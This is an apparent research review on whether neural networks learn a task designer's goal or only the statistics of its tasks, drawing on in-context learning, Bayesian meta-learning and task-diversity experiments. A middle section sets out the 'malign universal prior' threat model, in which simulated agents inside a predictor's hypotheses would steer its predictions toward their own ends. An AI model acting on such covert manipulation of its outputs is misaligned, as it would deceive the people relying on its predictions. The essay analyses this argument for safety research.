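Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, held that a pattern in some data is real if there is a description of the data more efficient than listing it bit by bit. Gładziejewski (2025), in *Real patterns, the predictive mind, and the cognitive construction*, takes this to mean that such regularities exist objectively, because of mathematical facts about how far data can be compressed. By that standard, the team's goal is a real pattern in the rooms once there are more than 150 of them, the table is one after 347, and the line-of-sight rule is one sooner than either. Dennett accepted that rival sets of beliefs and desires might explain everything someone does equally well, with no deeper fact to decide between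 them. His criterion is about the data, so it can't show which of these patterns a particular network has learned.

### The same choices under opposite goals

A more damaging problem is that behaviour may not determine a goal even for an observer who has all of it. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, studied attempts to infer what people want from what they do. They split behaviour into a reward function, which says how good each action is in each situation, and a planner, which turns the reward function into actions. Only the combination is observable. Applied to the puzzle team, their argument says that all of these fit:

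- The team wants solvers to search, and it chooses tasks well.
- The team wants solvers never to search, and it reliably chooses the tasks that serve this aim worst.
- The team wants nothing in particular and hides targets regardless.
- The team values each placement for its own sake, and simply makes the placement it values.

More data doesn't help, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume an observer who knows what the person would do in every situation. A preference for simplicity doesn't help much either, since a short instruction converts one pair of planner and reward into another. For example, putting a minus sign in front of both the planner and the reward turns the first description into the second. The last two descriptions can be built directly from the behaviour, so they are always close in length to the shortest pair available.

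They also argue, less formally, that the split people would find reasonable is longer than these degenerate ones because it has to include information about which choices are mistakes. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A reasonable account of these people's preferences would have to include the size of this bias for chocolate and for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want or what counts as rational, which observation alone can't supply.

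Critics have replied that the same argument would count against simplicity in physics, where few people consider it useless. Physicists split the history of the universe into laws and starting conditions, and that split also has degenerate versions, such as an empty starting point plus a "law" that lists everything that ever happened. Another reply is that the reasonable split can be complicated without being longer than its rivals. The shortest way to generate someone's behaviour might be to use their actual goals, and the degenerate versions, which are built from that behaviour, would then be slightly longer. Even the few bits added by two minus signs could matter, because a theory's prior probability falls exponentially with its length.

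The last of these replies depends on the programming language, since the mirror image will be shorter in some languages. The reply about length seems right, but it only shows that the reasonable split could be the shortest, and nobody has shown that it is. The comparison with physics is weaker, because a physicist who only wants to predict events doesn't need to settle where laws end and starting conditions begin, while someone who wants to know a designer's goal needs the split itself.

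The objection has a narrower effect for task streams than for human preferences in general, because experimenters can ask the team what it wanted and then test whether anything in the network tracks the stated goal. But it does undermine the idea that prediction pressure alone would single out that goal. The team that wants solvers to search and its mirror image produce the same rooms, so they give the same log loss on every task, including new kinds of task. The description on which the team values each placement for its own sake is different in practice, because a network sees only a finite stream. That description can either list the placements, which makes it the same as the table and impossible to extend to new layouts, or summarize them compactly, which makes it the line-of-sight rule restated as something the team wants.

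### Short descriptions that training doesn't find

The comparisons above are based on description length, but ordinary training doesn't minimize that length. Gradient descent, the usual method, changes the weights in small steps that reduce the loss, which corresponds to L(D|H) alone. The loss is 2 bits per familiar room whether the network has settled on the table or the goal, so reducing the loss on those rooms doesn't favor either one. Limited space doesn't favor the goal either, because 693 bits is very little for a network with millions of weights. Any preference for the shorter model has to come from how training proceeds, or from a continuing supply of new layouts that the table doesn't cover.

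One could add the missing term to the training objective. Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025) prove in *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* that suitable objectives exist for transformers, the type of network behind most language models. As the network's size and computing time grow, the best solution under such an objective compresses any dataset as well as the best possible two-part code, up to a constant.

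They then tried a training objective with a length term on parity, which means deciding whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd or even number of 1s. To find out what a good solution looks like, they compiled a short program into a transformer's weights. Stating these weights took about 870 bits, and the network was right on every test string, including strings outside the range of its training data. When they trained the same kind of network from random weights on the same objective, it also got every training example right. But its weights took 2.8 million bits to state, and it was right on only 60% of the strings outside the training range, where guessing would give about 50%. Ordinary training without the length term gave 56%.

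So a short solution existed and the objective favoured it, but the optimiser ended up with a solution more than 3,000 times as long. Training could likewise miss a designer's goal even when that goal gives by far the shortest description of a task stream. However, parity is known to be difficult for transformers, and Shaw and colleagues point out that trained networks are often far more compressible than their number of weights suggests. Ordinary training probably favours short descriptions more strongly on some kinds of task than on others, and we can't determine how strongly from description lengths alone.

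## Theory: why a single fixed designer may need no separate representation

*Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang and colleagues, 2019) analyzes networks that keep a memory of the current sequence and are trained on sequences from varied sources. If training brings the average log loss as low as it can go, such a network makes the same predictions as a Bayesian whose prior matches how common each source is in training.

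*Meta-Learned Models of Cognition* (Binz, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with insects. In its example, species' average lengths centre on 10 cm with a standard deviation of 3 cm, and individuals vary around their own species' average with a standard deviation of 2 cm. A biologist measures three specimens of a newly discovered species, at 16, 12 and 15 cm. Their average is 14.3 cm, but the best guess for a fourth is 13.8 cm, because most species are smaller. A network that trains on enough species will learn to lower its guess by about the same amount, although nobody has programmed Bayes' rule or the 10 cm average into it.

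### The formula and its conditions

Write τ for the source of a sequence, such as an insect species or the author of a batch of puzzles. The ideal probability for the next item x_n, given the items before it, is

ξ(x_n | x_1…x_{n−1}) = Σ_τ P(x_n | τ, x_1…x_{n−1}) × P(τ | x_1…x_{n−1}).

This formula averages the predictions that fit each source, weighting each prediction by how probable its source is given the items so far. It gave the 0.82 for a second top-row exit in Ana and Ben's puzzles.

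In *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025) restate the argument for current networks. The training program repeatedly clears the network's memory, picks a source at random, generates a sequence from it and adjusts the weights to reduce the log loss on that sequence. The average loss of any predictor π exceeds that of the ideal Bayesian predictor ξ by the Kullback–Leibler divergence D(ξ‖π), a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. This divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when π and ξ are identical. On the first exit of a batch, for example, the ideal probability of the top row is 1/2, and a network that gave it 0.7 would have 0.13 bits of excess loss on average.

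A real network can make the ideal predictions only if some setting of its weights produces them and training finds that setting. Binz and colleagues consider it fairly harmless to assume that such a setting exists, since a wide enough network can approximate any continuous function, but they know of no theorem that guarantees training will find the best setting.

The network also needs enough data. Wakayama and Suzuki (2026), in *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference*, show how data and capacity interact, for a simplified transformer and for squared error instead of log loss. They split the error into a "Bayes gap", which is the network's distance from the ideal predictor, and a remainder that no network can remove because the examples so far don't settle what the task is. Ignoring logarithmic factors, their upper bound on the Bayes gap grows in proportion to

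m^(−2α/d) + m/(pN) + 1/N,

where m is the number of features the network learns, N is the number of training sequences and p is their length. The constants α and d depend on how smooth the problem is and how many dimensions each example has. Extra features shrink the m^(−2α/d) term but enlarge m/(pN), so a bigger network gets closer to the ideal only if the data grows too.

There is some evidence that trained networks resemble exact Bayesian solutions in their internal computation as well as their outputs. *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues, 2020) compared the two on prediction tasks and on bandit tasks, in which an agent repeatedly chooses between options with unknown payoffs. They behaved alike, and their computational structure was similar in the sense that one could approximately simulate the other.

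### How much tracking the designer can save

The result has a simple consequence for designers. Let G be the designer of a batch and X_t the batch's task number t. Suppose the tasks are independent given G, so that once we know who is drawing the maps, the earlier maps give no further help with the next one. Compare an ideal predictor that uses the earlier tasks with one that knows how common each task is overall but ignores the earlier ones. The average saving on task t, in bits, is

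I(X_t; X_1…X_{t−1}) ≤ I(X_t; G) ≤ H(G).

Here I is mutual information, the average number of bits that knowing one thing saves in describing another, and H(G) is the entropy of G, the average number of bits needed to state who the designer is. The earlier tasks help predict the next one only through what they reveal about the designer, so they can't help more than knowing who the designer is. That knowledge can save at most H(G) bits on average.

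For Ana and Ben, H(G) is 1 bit. The average saving is at most about half a bit, the amount saved by knowing the author. This limit would reach the full bit only if Ana always put the exit on the top row and Ben never did.

With eight equally likely designers, the limit H(G) is log2(8), or 3 bits per task. It is lower if some designers are more common. If one of the eight makes 93% of the batches and the others make 1% each, H(G) is 0.56 bits. These limits are averages, but identifying one of the rare designers could save up to 6.6 bits on each of that designer's tasks.

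With one designer, H(G) is zero, so the saving is also zero. Genewein and colleagues' coin-flipping experiments show why. If a network trains on coins of every possible bias, the ideal probability of heads after eight heads in ten tosses is 9/12, because the tosses are evidence about which kind of coin it is. If every training sequence comes from one coin that lands heads 20% of the time, the ideal prediction stays at 20% even after ten heads in a row, because no other coin could have produced them. Similarly, if a single team designs every puzzle, an odd map from that team gives no reason to change the prediction for the next one.

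A network could therefore discard all information about each map before starting the next and still predict a single team's maps as well as possible. But *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (Genewein, Delétang and colleagues, 2023) proves that when there are several sources, a model without memory cannot in general match the ideal predictor, however large it is.

Having to work out the designer's identity also adds little to the ideal predictor's loss. Over the entire batch, it loses at most H(G) bits more than a predictor told the identity at the start. With eight equally likely designers, this limit is 3 bits, whether the batch contains ten tasks or ten thousand. Wakayama and Suzuki reach a similar conclusion in their setting, where uncertainty about the type of task shrinks exponentially with the number of examples.

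However, what a network has to remember for this purpose may look nothing like a designer. For Ana and Ben's exits, the network only needs to store how many more exits have been on the top row than elsewhere. Each extra top-row exit multiplies the odds in favour of Ana by nine, so three on the top row and one elsewhere make the odds 81 to 1. A network that keeps this running difference has a counter that identifies the source.

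The 3 bits for eight designers may also have nothing to do with their goals. If G combines a designer's goal and style, the saving from knowing G splits into two parts:

I(X_t; G) = I(X_t; goal) + I(X_t; style | goal).

When all eight designers follow the same brief, the goal part is zero, and anything the network gains by telling them apart comes from style. The goal part can be positive even with only one person, if that person has two goals.

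### Inferring a designer and storing a goal

The derivation covers what a network gains by inferring something from the maps it has just processed, not how its weights store what it knows before the first map. A single team's maps have a definite distribution, and a network that predicts them perfectly has to encode that distribution somehow. It might encode the rule that the obvious route fails, or the aim of teaching planning plus a method for choosing maps that serve that aim. If the two give the same probabilities, D(ξ‖π) is zero for both, so Ortega and colleagues' result gives no reason to expect one over the other, even if one is shorter.

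So H(G) = 0 implies that prediction gives the network no reason to infer the team's goal from context, because with one designer there is only one goal. The network could still store that goal in its weights. Storing a goal and inferring it from context are easy to confuse because a network trained on several designers with different goals might do both, storing the possible goals in its weights and using the context to choose among them.

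A probe for Ana and Ben works by finding a difference between activations on their batches. A goal that shaped the network's predictions on every map would produce no such difference, so a probe that found nothing would be weak evidence that the goal was absent. The structural similarity that Mikulik and colleagues found doesn't help detect such a goal either, because a Bayesian who is certain of the source has only one state of belief about it, which any network trivially matches.

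### Where a single designer still leaves something to infer

The most direct counter-case is a fixed team whose goal changes. Suppose the team draws some maps to teach planning and others to test memory, and after each map it has a 1 in 20 chance of switching goals without announcing it. Its current goal is then a latent variable. If the two goals are equally common, tracking the goal can save a predictor up to 1 bit per map, and the uncertainty never quite disappears because the team may always switch before the next map.

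Networks can learn to handle changes of this kind, at least in simple data. Genewein and colleagues (2023) trained networks on sequences of 0s and 1s in which the probability of a 1 changed at unmarked points. On sequences of 256 symbols, an LSTM predicted as well as the exact Bayesian method, which averages over many possible positions for the changes. These experiments changed a probability rather than a goal, though, and a network could handle the puzzle team's switches by tracking two kinds of map. The switches also have to be unpredictable. When every segment had the same length, a network could learn where the changes fell. Similarly, if the team switched goals on a fixed timetable, a network would only need to learn the timetable.

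A course of lessons is a different kind of exception, because its tasks are not independent given the designer. Each map helps to predict the next even when the same team draws every course, so the network predicts better if it tracks which lesson this is and how far it has progressed. Ortega and colleagues allow for something similar in their discussion of "spontaneous" meta-learning, in which data from a single generator is enough to produce a network that adapts in context. If one team's courses teach different skills, the skill being taught is part of the designer's goal, and inferring it could reduce the network's prediction loss by many bits.

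The theory is least helpful for tasks outside the training range. Genewein and colleagues (2025) distinguish mild from substantial novelty. A network trained on the whole range of coin biases can handle a coin whose exact bias never came up in training. But if a task requires predictions unlike those for any source in training, even an ideal predictor may not reach the right answer from examples alone, and its weights may need retraining. For less drastic shifts, Wakayama and Suzuki show that the shift adds a penalty to the Bayes gap in proportion to the distance between the old and new inputs.

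Open maps with one-way arrows have probability zero in a stream of walled maps, so the result doesn't constrain what the network predicts for them. Two networks that make identical, perfect predictions in training could therefore differ on the main test of a goal-level representation.

### An ideal predictor that starts with no data

H(G) is zero for a single team only if we treat the training stream's frequencies as known. They aren't known at the start of training, and a learner that considered every possible explanation of its data would have to include explanations that involve the team.

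The standard model of such a learner uses the Solomonoff prior, also called the universal prior. It covers every program that could have printed the data so far and halves a program's weight for each extra bit of length. Paul Christiano argued in 2016 that this predictor would give substantial weight to programs that contain whole worlds with agents in them. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (Xu, 2020) sets out the argument in detail.

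Xu's example is a predictor of what a certain person will type next. The program could simulate the person and their surroundings, the Earth, the universe from its beginning, or a different universe whose inhabitants simulate ours. The prior ignores running time, and the starting conditions of a universe may take fewer bits to state than those of the Earth, so the largest simulations may be the shortest programs. But these programs also need instructions for finding the typing within the simulation, and those instructions could be long.

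To show how a roundabout program can be the shortest, Xu invents a programming language in which the programmer has to type every character ten times, except inside quotation marks. The shortest program for nearly any purpose then puts ordinary code in quotation marks and passes it to a command that runs it. Including a world with agents may also add little to a program's length. Based on the Game of Life (a grid of cells that switch on and off by a simple rule), Xu roughly estimates that a universe that gives rise to agents with goals would take 10 to 1,000 bytes.

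These agents could make the prior "malign". If they worked out that people elsewhere were using it for important decisions, they would have a motive to make their world's output predict those people's data well, and then to bias the predictions in their own favour. Xu considers several objections, including that the agents would need huge resources to simulate other universes and that agents with different aims might cancel each other out. He replies that the simulations might still be worthwhile, and that one simple universe could dominate the others.

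The milder part of the argument is enough for the puzzle stream. One program that prints the maps simulates a world containing the team and copies out what the team draws. It would predict a switch to one-way arrows if the team was about to make one. This program is far longer than a rule about walls and routes, but over a long stream its better predictions can outweigh the extra length. Suppose the rule leaves 20 bits of each map unpredictable, or a million bits over fifty thousand maps. A simulation exact enough to reproduce the team's actual choices would save most of those bits, if chance plays little part in the simulated world's physics. An ideal predictor could therefore favour hypotheses that contain the makers of its data, even when there has only ever been one team.

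### Learners with limited computing power

No real network can run such a simulation. *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* adds that nobody can compute the universal prior, so agents inside a program could influence it but couldn't simulate anyone who uses it. They could simulate people who use a practical substitute, but a practical predictor would favour fast programs. A program that has to run an entire universe before answering is very slow, so the agents inside it couldn't influence those people.

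A commenter replied that understanding a process well enough to influence it often takes much less than running it. For example, one of ten experts advising a government doesn't need a copy of the government to guess which signals officials will trust. The essay's author answered that a small approximation can change the outcome entirely, as when a model of airflow leaves out the thin layer of air next to a wing. This dispute is unresolved, but it concerns agents who try to manipulate a predictor. The hypothesis that a team drew the maps doesn't require the team to know anything about the predictor, so the objection doesn't affect it.

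Limits on computation do affect it, although a mild penalty on slow programs isn't enough. Xu discusses the speed prior, which adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length. A simulation of 10^100 steps would add only about 332 bits, which is little compared with a million. A neural network has a much stricter limit because it performs a fixed amount of arithmetic for each prediction, so it can't run 10^100 steps.

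A review posted under Xu's essay argues that the problem could still arise in neural networks. According to the review, this requires a preference for simple explanations, hypotheses that refer directly to the predictor's own observations, and enough reasoning power to work out which simulators are likely to exist. A network trained only on eight-by-eight maps is very unlikely to have that much reasoning power.

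Even with the limit on computation, a model could use a simple approximation of the team, such as "whoever draws these maps avoids easy ones". The rule "the obvious route fails" takes about as little computation, and neither the Bayesian result nor the universal prior describes how gradient descent would arrive at one rather than the other.

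## Experiments that vary task diversity, training data and model size

Experimenters can measure whether gradient descent arrives at a list of tasks or at a rule for generating them, as long as the tasks are simple enough for someone to calculate the ideal predictions. The usual design starts with a program that draws a fixed number of tasks at random. A transformer then trains on sequences of examples. All the examples in a sequence come from one task on the list, but nothing labels the task, so the network has to adapt to it from the examples. Researchers call this ability in-context learning. They then compare the network's predictions with those of two ideal predictors:

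- The memorizing predictor has the list of training tasks as its prior.
- The generalizing predictor has as its prior the process from which the program drew the list.

The program is the designer here, and the network is trained only on the tasks on the list. If the network's predictions match the generalizing predictor's, the network has learned something about how the program makes tasks.

For example, suppose each task is an urn of red and blue balls, and the program makes every proportion of red equally likely. It draws two urns for training, one 50% red and the other 90% red. Somebody then draws 100 balls from a new urn, and 70 of them are red. The generalizing predictor gives the next ball a (70 + 1)/(100 + 2), or about 70%, chance of being red. The memorizing predictor considers only the two training urns. The draws are about 1,260 times as likely to come from the 50% urn as from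 the 90% urn, so it predicts about 50%.

On the training urns, however, the memorizing predictor has the lower average loss, because it is the ideal Bayesian predictor for this stream. Minimizing prediction loss alone therefore favours memorizing the list of training urns, and a network that behaves like the generalizing predictor has not reached the lowest possible training loss.

### The task-diversity threshold

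*Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) uses linear regression tasks. Each task is a set of eight weights drawn from a normal distribution. Each example pairs eight random inputs with their weighted sum, plus noise. A sequence has 16 examples, and the network predicts each sum from its inputs and the examples before it. The memorizing predictor averages the weight sets on the training list, counting those that better fit the examples more heavily. The generalizing predictor is ridge regression, a standard method that fits weights to the examples and pulls them slightly towards zero.

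Their main network had eight layers and trained on 128 million sequences, however many tasks there were. With 64 tasks, that was two million sequences per task, and with 32,768 tasks it was about 3,900. Each sequence had new inputs and noise, so the network could memorize tasks but not whole sequences.

With up to about 2^6 (64) training tasks, the network's error closely matched the memorizing predictor's. The network did as well as possible on those tasks but much worse than ridge regression on new ones. With more training tasks, its predictions moved towards those of ridge regression on both training and new tasks. It became much better than the memorizing predictor on new tasks, but its training loss was higher than the lowest possible.

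Raventós and colleagues also added data without adding tasks, by raising the number of sequences in each training step from 256 to 512 and then 1,024. For lists of up to about 2^14 tasks, more practice on each task favoured the list, as expected. But beyond a point between 2^14 and 2^15 tasks, which they call the task-diversity threshold, the extra data instead brought the network closer to ridge regression. Doubling the number of training steps gave the same threshold. A smaller network with four layers had its threshold at about 2^11.5, or 2,900 tasks, and training it for four times as long didn't change that.

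A network above the threshold might still be using a blurred version of the list, with each task stored imprecisely. To test this, Raventós and colleagues replaced each task on the memorizing predictor's list with a small cloud of possible tasks, choosing the cloud size that worked best on new tasks. The network still did better than this blurred list at moderate diversity. When they drew tasks from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than a normal distribution, the network above the threshold approached the ideal predictor for that distribution. This is fairly good evidence that the network had learned the shape of the task distribution, since a standard method such as ridge regression would have matched the ideal predictor only for normally distributed tasks.

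The threshold rose slowly as the tasks grew more complex, from roughly 2^14 tasks for 8 weights to 2^15 for 16 and 2^16 for 32. A list would need exponentially more entries to cover the possible weight sets equally well, so the network needed far fewer tasks than a coverage-based method would.

The distinction between tasks and examples also applies to puzzles, although none of these numbers do. Fifty thousand maps that follow one rule may count as examples of a single task, in which case adding more such maps would increase the data without increasing task diversity.

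### A trade-off between loss and complexity

Why would training ever stop short of the solution with the lowest loss? Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, explain it as a trade-off between loss and complexity. They trained transformers on urns, regression and a labelling task, with between 4 and 4,096 training tasks. They treat the network's output as a mixture of the two ideal predictors' outputs, and they calculate the weights in the mixture from

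log odds = γ N^(1−α) (L_G − L_M) − (K_M^β − K_G^β) ln 2.

The formula gives the odds of the memorizing predictor M against the generalizing predictor G after N training steps. L is a predictor's average loss on the training tasks and K is its complexity in bits. The constants α, β and γ come from fitting the formula to trained networks.

The formula closely resembles the two-part code from minimum description length. The first term is the advantage in loss, and the second is the extra length of the more complicated predictor. But evidence counts for less than in an ideal comparison, because N^(1−α) grows more slowly than N. To estimate K, Wurgaft and colleagues compressed the Python code for each predictor together with any data it needed, which for the memorizing predictor included the whole list of tasks. They used four compression programs and took the shortest result.

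They fitted the three constants on 80% of the combinations of task diversity and training time, and kept the rest to check the formula. Across 72 such grids, the formula explained an average of 97% of the variance in the networks' regression predictions, and it did about as well on the other tasks. The formula also explains the threshold. Early in training, the complexity term is larger and favours the generalizing predictor. The loss term grows with training, and for a short list it soon exceeds the complexity term. A longer list is more complicated to state and gives a smaller advantage in loss, so the switch comes later, perhaps after training has ended.

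These results bear on whether ordinary training favours short descriptions at all, which description lengths alone left open. On parity, training had missed a short solution and ended with one thousands of times longer. In these statistical tasks, networks behave as though longer descriptions are penalized. The size of that penalty is less certain, because Wurgaft and colleagues fitted it to the networks' behaviour and measured length in Python code, which is not how transformers store their predictors. In three of the labelling conditions, the formula worked well only after they multiplied the generalizing predictor's code length by five.

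### Generalization that appears and then fades

If the formula is right, a network can start with the general rule and lose it later. Setting the log odds to zero gives the time of the switch:

N* = [(K_M^β − K_G^β) ln 2 / (γ (L_G − L_M))]^(1/(1−α)).

With α = 0.5, for instance, doubling the ratio in brackets would quadruple the time. Wurgaft and colleagues found that the time did rise more than proportionally with the number of tasks. For urns, training runs of 100,000 steps were enough to show the switch with up to 128 tasks, but the researchers used 2 million steps for 256 tasks and 10 million for 512. In the longest runs, the switch came even later than the formula predicted.

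Two simplified mathematical models have the same pattern. In *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026), the training loss always falls, but the test loss rises during training when there are few tasks and falls throughout when there are many. *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* (2026) uses documents generated from hidden topics. Above a certain number of topics, the model first learns a general solution and later replaces it with one specialised to the training topics. The general solution lasts longer when there are more topics. The losses of real transformers on this data depended on the number of training words divided by the number of entries in a full table of how often each topic uses each word (the number of topics times the vocabulary size). How strongly training favours learning the table thus depends on how much data there is per entry, much as the table of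 rooms was worth its length only when layouts recurred.

Researchers disagree about what would happen with unlimited training. Raventós and colleagues argue that above the threshold a network keeps getting closer to the generalizing predictor. As evidence, they found that networks trained on very many tasks end up in the same low-loss region of weight space as a network trained on unlimited tasks, whereas a high-loss barrier separates that region from networks trained on fewer than 2^13 tasks. Wurgaft and colleagues reply that a network can approach both predictors at once. In their regression runs with 256 and 512 tasks, it approached the memorizing one faster, so they expect the network to end up closer to that predictor unless the two become practically identical. The two groups' measurements are compatible, but they extrapolate from them differently. These runs also used far fewer tasks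 than those in which Raventós and colleagues saw the reversal, so they cast doubt on the earlier claim without refuting it.

Either way, the timing of an inspection matters. Somebody who tests the puzzle network halfway through training might find a general rule that is gone by the end. They couldn't detect this change from the training loss, because it keeps falling as the network moves from the rule towards the list.

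### Recovering a network's prior by sampling

Most of these experiments compare predictions, but a match can mislead because predictors with different beliefs can make the same prediction. For example, one predictor may be certain that half the balls in an urn are red. Another may think it equally likely that the balls are all red or all blue. Both give probability 1/2 to a red first ball.

*What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?* (Aswadi, Ma and Wei, 2026) describes a regression with two weights in which comparing average predictions can't distinguish two different priors. After one example with inputs (1, 1) and a sum of 1, both priors lead to the same best guess for the weights, (0.5, 0.5), so both predict an average of 0 for the inputs (1, −1). One is a normal prior, under which the most likely sum is near 0. The other makes some weights likely to be zero or nearly zero, so the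 distribution of possible sums has two separate peaks, one on each side of 0.

Their alternative is to let the network continue its own output. An experimenter gives the network no initial draws, samples a long sequence ball by ball, and records the proportion of red. Repeating this many times gives a distribution of proportions, which is the network's implicit prior over urns. One of the two imagined predictors would produce about half red in every run, and the other would produce a single colour in every run. If the experimenter starts the network with some real draws from an urn, the same procedure gives its updated distribution for that urn.

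Aswadi and colleagues applied this to urns, regression and Markov chains (sequences in which each symbol depends on the one before). With four or eight training tasks, the recovered priors matched the training lists. As the number of tasks grew, the recovered beliefs moved from the memorizing predictor's towards the generalizing predictor's. At intermediate numbers of tasks, they moved towards the generalizing predictor's early in training and then moved back. For the urns, the sampled beliefs revealed the threshold, but comparing predictions after prompts of 16 balls did not.

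The method relies on mathematical conditions that nobody has verified for trained transformers. When a regression task came from outside the training list, the recovered beliefs matched neither ideal predictor, and Aswadi and colleagues don't know whether the network or the method caused the mismatch. They also found it hard to tell the two priors apart when the list contained many tasks, because drawing tasks from a long enough list is much like drawing them from the process that produced it.

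An experimenter could apply the idea to the puzzle network by letting it generate maps from nothing. The maps would give its prior over tasks, including any kind it wasn't trained on, but not a prior over purposes. The procedure needs a formula that calculates the hidden quantity, such as the proportion of red balls, from a finished sequence, and there is no such formula for calculating the team's goal from a series of maps.

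### Capacity as a lever in both directions

Network size could affect the outcome in opposite ways. A small network may be unable to store a list of tasks and so learn a compact rule instead. A large network may have room for the list, or for a rule too complicated for a small network.

In *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026) separated size from data most carefully. They trained transformers on dice, regression and Markov chains. Three common tasks made up 90% of the sequences, and a varying number of rare tasks shared the rest. As the number of rare tasks grew, the network moved from the memorizing to the generalizing predictor. But each rare task also had less data, which might have caused the transition. When Yan and colleagues kept the data per rare task constant, the transition disappeared over the range they could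 test. Widening the network from 32 to 512 dimensions only increased the number of tasks needed for the transition.

Gagnon, Elmoznino and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Token Prediction Should be Ambiguity-Sensitive*, compared how well transformers of four sizes infer a source. They used about 12,000 sequence generators assembled from shared parts, for which they could calculate the ideal predictions exactly.

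| Experiment | What changed in the network | Was size varied separately from data? | Effect of a larger network |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Raventós and colleagues | Width and depth | Yes | Higher threshold for the small network, but width made no difference to the main one |
| Wurgaft and colleagues | Width of the feed-forward layers | Yes | More memorizing |
| Yan and colleagues | Overall width | Yes, with a separate test of data per task | Generalizing begins only with more tasks |
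| Gagnon and colleagues | Overall size, in four steps | Yes, with the same pool of generators | Predictions closer to the Bayesian ideal |

The first three results support the idea that larger networks keep lists for longer, up to a point. In Wurgaft and colleagues' formula, the fitted complexity penalty β fell exponentially as the feed-forward layers widened. Raventós and colleagues also found that stronger weight decay, a penalty on large weights, lowered the threshold but worsened the networks' overall performance.

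Gagnon and colleagues' experiment is the best evidence here that increasing model size also improves inference. Their larger networks came closer to the ideal on long sequences, where the evidence had mostly identified the generator. Networks of every size fell short early in a sequence, when many generators were still possible, though the larger ones fell short by less. Training more on short sequences didn't help. If puzzle networks behave the same way, they will be weakest on a designer's first few maps, where identifying the designer would improve predictions most. Raventós and colleagues moved to a 12-layer network for regression with 32 weights, one expressive enough to match ridge regression at that size, which hints that even the compact rule requires some capacity.

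*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) offers a way to reconcile these findings by describing two thresholds instead of one. The first arises because memorizing slows down as the number of tasks grows, while the general solution forms at about the same rate. The second probably arises because a network has limited capacity to store tasks and retrieve them reliably. More data or training time would help a network memorize tasks beyond the first threshold but not the second.

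Findings on the effect of more data per task still conflict. Yan and colleagues conclude that data per task drives the transition, and that more data per task favours the list. Raventós and colleagues found that above their threshold, it favours the general rule. Keeping data per task constant requires more total data as the number of tasks grows, so the tests by Yan and colleagues may not have included enough tasks for the effect to reverse.

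### What the general solution contains

In the urn example, a network that matches the generalizing predictor has at most a very small model of the process that made its tasks. The predictor's formula is (r + 1)/(n + 2) for r reds in n balls. The counts r and n come from the current sequence, and the program that drew the urns contributes only the added 1 and 2. In ridge regression, the program contributes the slight pull towards zero.

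The networks' internal activations fit this description. Yan and colleagues found two sets of directions in activation space, almost at right angles to each other. The first represents the common training tasks, and the network uses the second for new tasks. When they suppressed the second set, the network lost between 85% and nearly 100% of what it gained from examples of new tasks, but at most 4% of what it gained from examples of the common ones. Suppressing the first set did the reverse. So a network can contain both solutions at once, and the one that generalizes encodes statistics of the current sequence, such as how often each side of the die has come up.

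Success on new tasks doesn't guarantee that the network has learned the right process either. *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026) proves, for a simplified setting, that diverse training can let a network solve tasks that the training process would never produce, and reports the same effect in transformers. Similarly, a puzzle network that solved easy maps as well as hard ones would handle maps the team would never choose, but it would not have learned that the team never keeps an easy map, which is the one thing the team's purpose determines.

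The samplers in all these experiments are probability distributions with no goals, so even a network that recovered one perfectly would not have found a designer's goal. The experiments can show whether a network learns the rule that generates its tasks or only memorizes the tasks it was trained on. To test whether it also learns the reason behind the rule, an experimenter needs tasks that somebody chose for a purpose, along with matched tasks that have the same statistics but no purpose.

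## Experiments that separate a designer's rule from its statistical traces

Kumar, Dasgupta and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-Learning of Structured Task Distributions in Humans and Machines*, built matched tasks of this kind to study rules, though their rules served no purpose. People and neural networks played a game on a seven-by-seven board of covered tiles, with one red tile showing. Each click uncovered a red or blue tile, and the player had to uncover every red tile while uncovering as few blue ones as possible.

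A program placed the red tiles by applying one of three rules over and over, with a 1 in 2 chance of stopping after each step:

- A chain grows in a straight line from the first red tile, by one tile at each end.
- A tree branches in two directions at right angles and never fills a two-by-two block.
- A loop consists of two-by-two red blocks, each joined to the last along one edge.

Rules like these leave statistical traces. For example, red tiles usually touch other red tiles on all three kinds of board. A player who relies only on this pattern will find a whole chain but will probably uncover some blue tiles beside it. Using the rule can help the player do better, because a chain that extends three tiles to the left of the first red tile also extends three tiles to the right.

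### Boards with the traces but not the rule

To tell these two kinds of player apart, Kumar and colleagues needed boards with the rule's statistical traces but not the rule itself. They trained a separate small network to fill in a missing tile on rule-built boards, which it did with about 99% accuracy. Then they took a board of random colours, covered one tile at a time, and chose its colour at random using the network's probabilities. They went through the whole board 20 times to produce each control board, a procedure called Gibbs sampling. The control boards did not differ significantly from the rule-built boards in the balance of red and blue, or in how often neighbouring tiles or groups of three matched, but they need not form a chain, a tree or a loop.

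The main agent was an LSTM trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program adjusts the network's weights so that it earns more reward. Kumar and colleagues trained separate agents on the two kinds of board, for a million games each, and tested them on boards not used in training. They also recruited 25 people for each kind of board, who played 24 of the test boards without training.

People uncovered fewer blue tiles on the rule-built boards than on the controls, while the agents uncovered fewer on the controls (p < 0.0001 for both). On rule-built boards, people's success rate rose in the second half of a game, as expected if they first worked out the shape and then completed it. The agents' success rate rose only on the controls. On one chain board, people stopped making mistakes once they had identified the line, while agents kept uncovering blue tiles.

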